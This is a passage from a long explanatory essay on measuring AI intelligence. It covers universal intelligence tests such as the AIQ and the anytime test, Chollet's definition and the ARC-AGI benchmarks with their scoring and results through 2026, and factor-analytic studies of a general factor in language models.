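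Suppose an assistant must choose among 1,024 possible itineraries from Lisbon to Oslo. If it books the best one, it has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, because only 1 in 1,024 itineraries is that good. If it books the fourth best, it has shown 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024 are at least that good. Yudkowsky suggested dividing this figure by the resources used, so that a system that finds the best itinerary by trying them all scores lower than one that finds it quickly.

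Optimisation power depends on which outcomes the observer counts as possible, though not on program lengths. If the observer also counts about a million bookings to the wrong cities, the score for the same correct booking rises to about 20 bits. The observer must also know what the system prefers, which is easy when the tester sets the goal but hard when the observer is watching an unfamiliar system. The formula scores one outcome under one set of preferences, so it does not specify how to combine scores for different goals.

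Another proposal scores a system across many goals and accounts for how much the tester had to modify it for each one. A weather vane points into the wind very well, but the tester would have to rebuild it almost completely to make it do anything else, while a flexible system needs only a short instruction. For each goal, the tester finds the system's best performance at each size of modification and gives less credit for larger modifications. The tester then adds up the results over all goals, giving more weight to the more important ones.

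Suppose a system can be modified only by giving it a text file of instructions, and the credit for each success halves with every kilobyte needed. An assistant that succeeds at 80 per cent of bookings with almost no instructions, and at all of them with 3 kilobytes, scores 0.8 + 0.2/8 = 0.825. A program that can do nothing without a 3-kilobyte script, but succeeds at every booking with one, scores 1/8 = 0.125.

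This measure suits language models quite well because users modify them mainly by writing instructions, and an outside observer can record the length of those instructions. It also draws attention to elicitation, which most scores leave out. But the tester has to decide how to measure the size of a modification, how steeply to discount it and how much each goal matters. Those decisions can reverse a ranking, as can a change of reference machine.

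### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a test that runs on an ordinary computer, and called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Each environment in the test is a program, generated by picking random symbols until the symbol that ends the program comes up. The agent interacts with each environment for a fixed number of turns, and the test records its reward. The AIQ is the average reward across the environments.

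This sampling method avoids calculating K. Each additional random bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often, in roughly the proportions the formula requires. But the tester never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that generates it.

The AIQ test used BF as its reference machine. BF is a tiny programming language with eight commands that move along a tape, change the number at the current position, read, write and loop. The test added a command that produces random symbols and scaled the rewards to run from −100 to 100. It excluded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a turn, which left about 90 per cent of the environments. It also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

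All the agents were learning algorithms. Freq tracks which action has earned the highest average reward and ignores its observations. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and was tested in three versions, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ). MC-AIXI, the most advanced agent, approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which ran too slowly.

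With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from lowest to highest: random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others kept their order. It seemed to learn slowly because its model of the world was more complex, and attempts to make it score as well on short runs failed. An AIQ score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of turns. The original formula avoids this problem only because it gives every agent unlimited turns.

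The ranking held when Legg and Veness used tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, allowed more computation per turn, or swapped the order in which the agent received observations and rewards. But these are all small variations on BF, the only reference machine they tried. They found it somewhat encouraging that BF was also the first, since they had not searched for a machine that gave the right answer. The same ranking on a second machine with a quite different design would have been much better evidence.

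It is harder to judge whether the AIQ measures intelligence. The agents ranked in the expected order, but the expectation was the designers' own, and Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. The environments also give some reason for caution. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, and many with 30 looked incomprehensible to the researchers. It is unclear how much either kind resembles the problems that people use intelligence to solve.

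*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the AIQ test in three experiments, one with the default settings, one that varied the number of actions and one that varied the observations. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning programs matched the original ones well, but those for MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated agent, did not. The AIQ thus looks fairly reliable for simple agents, though a measure of machine intelligence matters most for sophisticated ones.

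### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, thought that sampling from the formula was not enough, because the formula gives too much weight to simple environments. By their estimate, the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the total weight. An agent could therefore score well by mastering trivial environments, while a highly intelligent agent that was careless in them would score badly.

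Giving more weight to complex environments does not solve the problem by itself, because an environment with a long description can still be an easy task. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine an environment where one sequence of n two-way choices leads to a rich and difficult world and every other sequence leads somewhere trivial. An agent choosing at random would reach the difficult world on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, so most agents would never see what makes the environment complex.

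They therefore proposed several restrictions. Environments must respond to what the agent does, which means that at every point at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a set number of turns. This excludes environments that always give the same reward and those where an early mistake leaves the agent unable to affect its later rewards. The agent can still make serious mistakes, because it may never get back to where it was. Draughts would fail this requirement, since some positions lose whatever the player does, but the tester could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25. The complexity measure also includes the environment's slowest response time, so that the test finishes in a reasonable time.

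Even with good environments, a single number loses information. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drew imaginary curves showing how four agents might perform as environments become more complex. With the same curves, agent 2 comes second if the score depends mostly on simple environments. If the score depends on the most complex ones, agent 2 comes last with 0.15, and the other three tie at 0.2. Some researchers prefer to report generality separately, meaning how evenly a system succeeds up to a given level of difficulty.

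The number of turns also matters. A brilliant agent in a very complex environment may do no better than a random one because it has not yet seen enough to work out the rules. More turns would help, but they would leave the tester less time for other environments.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level, so it doesn't have to spend most of its time on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They intended it for animals, people, machines and extraterrestrials of any speed and any level of intelligence. When they proposed the design in 2010, no one had yet used it to test an agent.

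### Twenty people against Q-learning

The following year, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2011) put a simplified version into practice in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They gave the same test to 20 people and to Q-learning, by then a standard textbook method. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each player moved between cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, but the player had to discover which was which. The screen showed both as neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have given people an unfair hint. The test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each, and 350 moves in all, which would take a person about 20 minutes.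 Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random would average zero.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither side gained a lead as the number of cells increased. With only 20 tests on each side, the published statistics are compatible with a true lead of roughly 0.09 for the program or 0.05 for the people, so any advantage the people had on this test must have been small.

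The set-up may partly explain the result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings in environments of this kind. The program also started each environment afresh, while people carried over memories and habits from the previous one. Good and Evil did not react to the player, and the environments did not adapt to the player's level, so the experiment did not try out the full anytime test.

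Both the people and the program earned less when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex, as expected if complexity makes an environment harder. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for Q-learning. Because the scores made sense within each group, a researcher who had tested only people or only programs might have found little wrong with them.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the test was probably not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Plenty of evidence from outside the test supported this judgement. The people in the experiment could teach, write papers and find their way around a strange city, and the program could do none of these things. A score meant to reflect success in a wide range of environments should have shown a large difference between them.

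Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the choice of environments was mainly at fault. A distribution that favours short descriptions produces mostly simple patterns, and they thought that even its more complex environments left almost no room for rich interaction. The player has no one to cooperate with and cannot build up knowledge over time. Legg and Veness similarly suggested that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted future tests to give more weight to environments that react to the player and reward social skill and accumulated knowledge, although they recognised that such tests might measure what a system already knows.

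A defender of universal intelligence could accept the result instead. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. On that view the test was right, and people are less universally intelligent than they think. The position is consistent, but it makes the score much less useful. Someone choosing between a person and a program to run an office would learn almost nothing from scores as close as 0.237 and 0.259.

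## Should a test reward skill or the speed of learning something new?

The people who scored about the same as Q-learning could have learned many things that it could not, but their scores did not show this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that intelligence tests should measure this ability to learn. He also thought that testers should stop looking for a universal scale and instead compare machines with people on tasks that people can do.

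### Buying skill

We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned the game and could have learned many other things in the same way. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can raise its skill without making it any better at learning.

Developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the method down as a program, the program will solve the puzzle, but only the engineer has used intelligence. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof.

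Developers can also raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet describes something like Block's lookup table, except that it handles a new situation by finding the most similar one it has stored. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game without ever getting better at handling unfamiliar situations. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

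### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He considers this efficiency in relation to priors (what the system knows before it encounters the tasks), experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the final test differs from that practice).

The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. During training, the system writes a "skill program" to handle the task, then uses feedback on the program's responses to write a better one. When training ends, the last program is tested on new situations without the system's help, and its score is the measure of skill. Intelligence is a property of the system rather than the program, and it is higher when the system produces more skill from the same knowledge and practice.

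Suppose two assistants learn to use an unfamiliar booking site, and both eventually complete 90 per cent of bookings. One needed 10 practice bookings and the other 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although they would score the same on a test of skill. If the first assistant's developers had given it the site's manual, the comparison would be much less clear.

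An outside observer can measure a system's final skill and count the practice it gets during the test. The observer usually cannot measure how much the system had learned or been given before the test, because developers rarely disclose all of a model's training data or everything they built in. Without this information, the observer cannot measure the generalisation difficulty either, since a puzzle that is new to one system may closely resemble thousands that another has practised. Even with full access, the observer could only approximate Chollet's formal measure, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly.

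The tester has to choose which range of tasks to cover. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents and compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore limits the range to human tasks and uses human learners as the standard.

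Since testers can't measure a system's prior knowledge, Chollet proposed tasks on which most of it would be useless. The tasks should require only "core knowledge", a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. These assumptions are that objects hold together and persist, that some objects pursue goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that one thing can be inside or outside another. Chollet excluded language and learned symbols such as arrows. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the exact list of assumptions.

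### A grid puzzle

Chollet published the paper in 2019 with his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver is then given a new first grid and must produce the second.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the test, reproduces a typical puzzle. The first grid of each pair contains red line segments. In the second, each segment is surrounded by a cyan diamond that is symmetrical about the red line. The solver sees only two such pairs, and has to treat the red cells as lines, notice the symmetry and work out how large each diamond should be. It then draws the diamonds on a new grid where the lines are arranged differently.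 Every cell must be right, but the solver gets two attempts.

The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. Learning efficiency affects the score only through the test's design, because each puzzle has its own rule and the solver gets very few examples of it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the format but made the rules harder, for instance by requiring several steps that each depend on the one before. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

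ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and describes all of ARC-AGI-2 as solvable by humans. This doesn't mean a typical person can solve every puzzle. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the average participant scored 60 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts typical human performance nearer 50 per cent and questions whether a puzzle that two people in nine can solve is fair.

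### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

In the game ls20, the player learns by pressing keys that they move a small block through a maze. Each move shortens a bar on the screen, and when the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. One spot in the maze changes a pattern displayed in the corner, and the block can enter the exit only when this pattern matches the one on the exit. A player who works this out on the first level can head for the exit much more directly on the second, but later levels add other things to change. Of the 13 people who tried ls20 in ARC Prize's study,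 six completed all seven levels.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction. A program pressing keys at random gets through the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize usually required that a random program pass a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers also checked that the games differed. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

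### Relative human action efficiency

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs. An action is anything that affects the game, including restarting a level. For level l of a game, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the system took. The level score is

S(l) = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

or zero if the system doesn't finish the level. The technical report prints this as min(1.15, h/a)², which would allow a score as high as 1.32. However, both the report's explanation and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* put the maximum at 1.15.

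Later levels count for more. If the game has n levels and the system completes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S(1) + 2·S(2) + … + n·S(n)) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The first fraction stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), is the average of E over all the games.

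Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

The weighted level scores add up to 5.95. Dividing by 15 gives a score of 0.397, or about 40 per cent, even though the system finished four of the five levels.

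Squaring each game's score can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system matches the human baseline on half the games and fails the rest completely, while another finishes every game but takes one and a half times as many actions as a person. Without the square, the second system would win by 67 per cent to 50. With it, the second scores only 44 per cent. ARC Prize chose the square because it thought half credit was too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that there is no good reason for so steep a penalty. The choice depends on whether a tester cares more about finishing the games or about finishing them in few actions.

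RHAE comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles does, because wasted exploration lowers the score. But it measures only practice inside the game. It doesn't penalize a system for reasoning at length between moves or for what it learned before the test.

### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions beyond those that the AI systems got. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, usually about ten people to a game. ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two people completed every level.

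The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. It originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this in April 2026 after finding that a lucky early choice could set a baseline that good reasoning could not match. This change and a rise in the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 together added about half a percentage point to scores.

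ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as 100 per cent solvable by humans, though people completed every level in only 145 of 342 plays (42 per cent) of the 25 public games. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

The baseline for each level also leaves out players who got stuck before finishing it, so the "median person" on a late level is the median of those who were good enough to complete it. For the last level of bp35, that is the slower of two people. This makes the human standard higher than a typical participant's performance, and rather unstable on some levels.

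### Results from 2019 to December 2026

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and it solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Language models made little difference until developers found ways for them to adapt during the test. In 2024 an entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. That December OpenAI's o3, which worked through problems at length before answering, improved the score substantially again, at about $4,500 a puzzle. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above 96 per cent for about $7 a puzzle.

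| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best open-source competition entry | 53.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, NVARC | 24.03% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
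| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, Fields Model | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Competition winner, Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

The competition scores are not directly comparable with those of the big commercial models. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, and NVARC's winning entry cost only $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The ARC Prize 2026 results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track, and four teams passed 85 per cent, the threshold for that track's Grand Prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). No team won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

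ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in about six months. At its release, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

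By the benchmark's own standard, GPT-6 Astra learns these games more efficiently than people do. The 96 per cent figure does not show how much more efficiently. Neither does the score, because a system needs only about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline to reach the maximum on a level. Other measures of efficiency, such as cost, favour people. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its participants around $15 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus.

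### Whose learning does the score measure?

Thousands of engineers have now spent years on these tests. Chollet's own argument suggests that a high score may therefore reflect what the developers have learned about the format as well as what the system can learn for itself.

There is good evidence that this happened with the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles will then resemble ones the model has trained on, even though the exact puzzles are new. ARC Prize believes that leading models were exposed to similar puzzles in training, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned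 neither the test nor the code. The 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent.

Some quite narrow systems also do well. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for rules using hand-built detectors for core knowledge. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. These may be clever ways of solving grid puzzles, but neither system would be useful for an unrelated task such as booking a flight.

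In the games, engineers can put their own knowledge into the harness. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored zero on bp35 with or without it. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited tr87 but not bp35. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another system, whose interface was designed for ARC-AGI-3. It cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically used about a quarter fewer actions than the human baseline.

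Engineering and learning can be hard to separate even within one system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training decisions rather than any single one. Yet nobody trained the system on the games in the test. It tries short sequences of actions, records which of its guesses about the rules have held up, and saves useful scripts. Frieder chose that procedure, but the system still had to discover each game's rules.

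ARC Prize's main defence is to keep tasks hidden. It published only 25 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games, and designed them to be easier than the hidden ones and to have different mechanics. It leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because those scores are easy to inflate. To demonstrate this, it released a program that gets 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

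Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but they do less to prevent familiarity with the format. Every hidden game uses the same grid and the same few controls, relies on the same core knowledge and begins with an easy level. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games with those features, giving it useful priors without seeing any hidden game. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and says it tries to discount the resulting gains "to the extent possible". It may not be able to discount much of the gain for a commercial model whose training is secret.

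New versions of a test are a better check, because developers have not yet had time to prepare for them. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which both use grid puzzles, but 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. A person who was good at the puzzles would surely have done better at the games. The drop suggests that much of the model's earlier success came from skill at one kind of puzzle.

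The drop probably exaggerates the weakness. ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration, which the grid puzzles never tested, and its scoring gives little credit for succeeding slowly. Poor elicitation may also have lowered the score. OpenAI blames the official harness for much of the low score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

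GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to attribute to engineering for one format, because the model is general-purpose and the games it played were hidden. But the model appeared months after the public games did, and outsiders do not know how much similar material OpenAI used in training. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Testing the existing version of GPT-6 Astra on it, before OpenAI can train a successor on anything similar, would give a fairer measure of how well the model learns something new.

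## Do AI systems that do well on one test do well on the others?

Claude Opus 4.6 did well on grid puzzles and very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that is only one case. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers collect the scores of many models on many tests and check whether models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on the others. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have used it on people for more than a century.

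### Spearman's finding in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated, the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If two tests have the same spread of scores and correlate at 0.5, people who score 10 points above average on one are typically about 5 points above average on the other.

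Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or g. Later psychologists added narrower abilities beneath g. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* describes about nine broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and spatial ability.

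Psychologists can measure g well but still dispute what it is. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, independently built sets of tests give general factors that correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and g predicts people's education and job performance. Some psychologists think g is a real capacity, such as the efficiency of the nervous system, while others accept the statistical pattern but deny that any single capacity causes it.

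### The arithmetic of a general factor

With factor analysis, researchers look for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations they see. In the simplest version there is one factor, and a test-taker's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the general factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly the score depends on g), and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. All scores are first rescaled to have the same average and spread. If the e terms are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

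Principal component analysis is a closely related method. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. A number called the first eigenvalue measures how much that sum captures. Suppose there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.875. Each row of the table of correlations then contains a 1, for the test's correlation with itself, and four entries of 0.875. Because the tests are interchangeable, the best sum weights them equally, and the first eigenvalue is simply the total of a row:

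1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5

Each test contributes one unit of variation, which makes five units in all, so the first component accounts for 4.5/5, or 90 per cent.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests and the method used. Even five completely unrelated tests would give a first component that accounts for 20 per cent of the variation, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.475, roughly the human average, the first component accounts for 58 per cent with five tests but 52 per cent with twelve. Principal component analysis also tries to capture random error and the variation specific to each test, whereas factor analysis separates these out, so the two methods give different percentages for the same scores. The average correlation is often safer to compare.

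### What researchers found in language models

The first studies had few models to work with. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors fitted the data better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text), and concluded that the models' capabilities were not a single ability. The three factors were positively correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. But the statistical model fitted poorly, as expected with barely more models than tasks, so the number of factors is uncertain. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on the language modelling factor, so some kinds of training may raise one ability while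 lowering another.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which were left after they removed near-duplicates from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Scores on all 12 tests were positively correlated with each other, and the average correlation was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent typical in people. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge.

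Measurement error partly explains why test scores correlate less strongly in people than in language models. Random error lowers correlations, so if two human tests each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will be measured as 0.48. The language-model tests had a median reliability of 0.97. The choice of tests probably matters too, since nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and none tested spatial ability. Three of the knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost interchangeable. But verbal tests given to people correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60, so neither explanation seems to account for the whole gap.

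In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every test had a loading above 0.76 on it. The factor may not extend far beyond tests of that kind. Scores on a set of image puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with a benchmark average, but the comparison covered at most ten models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

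*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, has the largest sample of the five. It covers 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks that range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between parts was 0.64.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
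|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component, 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Largest of five factors, 72% of the variation they share |

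Krakauer's figure of 90 per cent of the variance is the highest, but much of the difference comes from the method used to calculate it. Ilić and Gignac reported 66 per cent for 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73. Principal components analysis of the same tests would have given at least 75 per cent.

Language models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, and this tendency is stronger than it is in people.

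### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer's main claim is that the tendency for models that do well on one test to do well on others grew stronger and then weaker. He gathered published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and divided that time into four periods. For each period, he calculated the first component of the scores on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

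| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, developers all relied on bigger models and more data until early 2024, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, especially by building models that reason at length before answering, and the share fell from 92 to 64 per cent.

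Each period contains only three to eight models, far too few to establish this. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores at random 10,000 times to see how large the first component becomes when the tests are unrelated. With seven models and four benchmarks, it exceeded 64 per cent about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with four models, so the figure for the last period is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Krakauer calls that result descriptive. He is more confident about the earlier fall, because the first component's share dropped from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods on a set of five benchmarks. But that comparison has seven models on each side, and with seven models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96.

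The benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the best models. When all the models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and partly random, so correlations between benchmarks fall even if the models have not specialised.

Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs may also come mostly from the method used. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that improving one ability weakens another. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. For five tests with equal spread, this alone makes the average correlation −1/4. The result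 would have been much the same even if improving one ability never weakened another. The way the benchmarks grouped after the removal is more informative. Competition mathematics went with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic went with programming.

Specialisation may well have happened. Researchers could test this by giving 50 or more models from a single year the same tests, all hard enough to separate the best models.

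### Are later models simply better at everything?

Scores on different tests can be positively correlated without a general ability causing the correlation. Suppose that scores on two tests are unrelated among models released in the same month, but that each new generation scores 20 points higher on both. Pooling several generations will then produce a strong correlation that reflects only the models' release dates.

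Krakauer tested this explanation by fitting a straight line for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its release date. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in scores. He then compared how far models scored above or below these lines on each benchmark. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell only from 90 to 77 per cent. Models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one test usually did so on the others. At least in these 19 models, general progress therefore makes the factor look stronger but does not fully explain it.

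But models released at the same time differ in other ways that could affect every score, most obviously in size. Developers often release small, cheap models alongside large ones.

### Model size and Kearns's thesis

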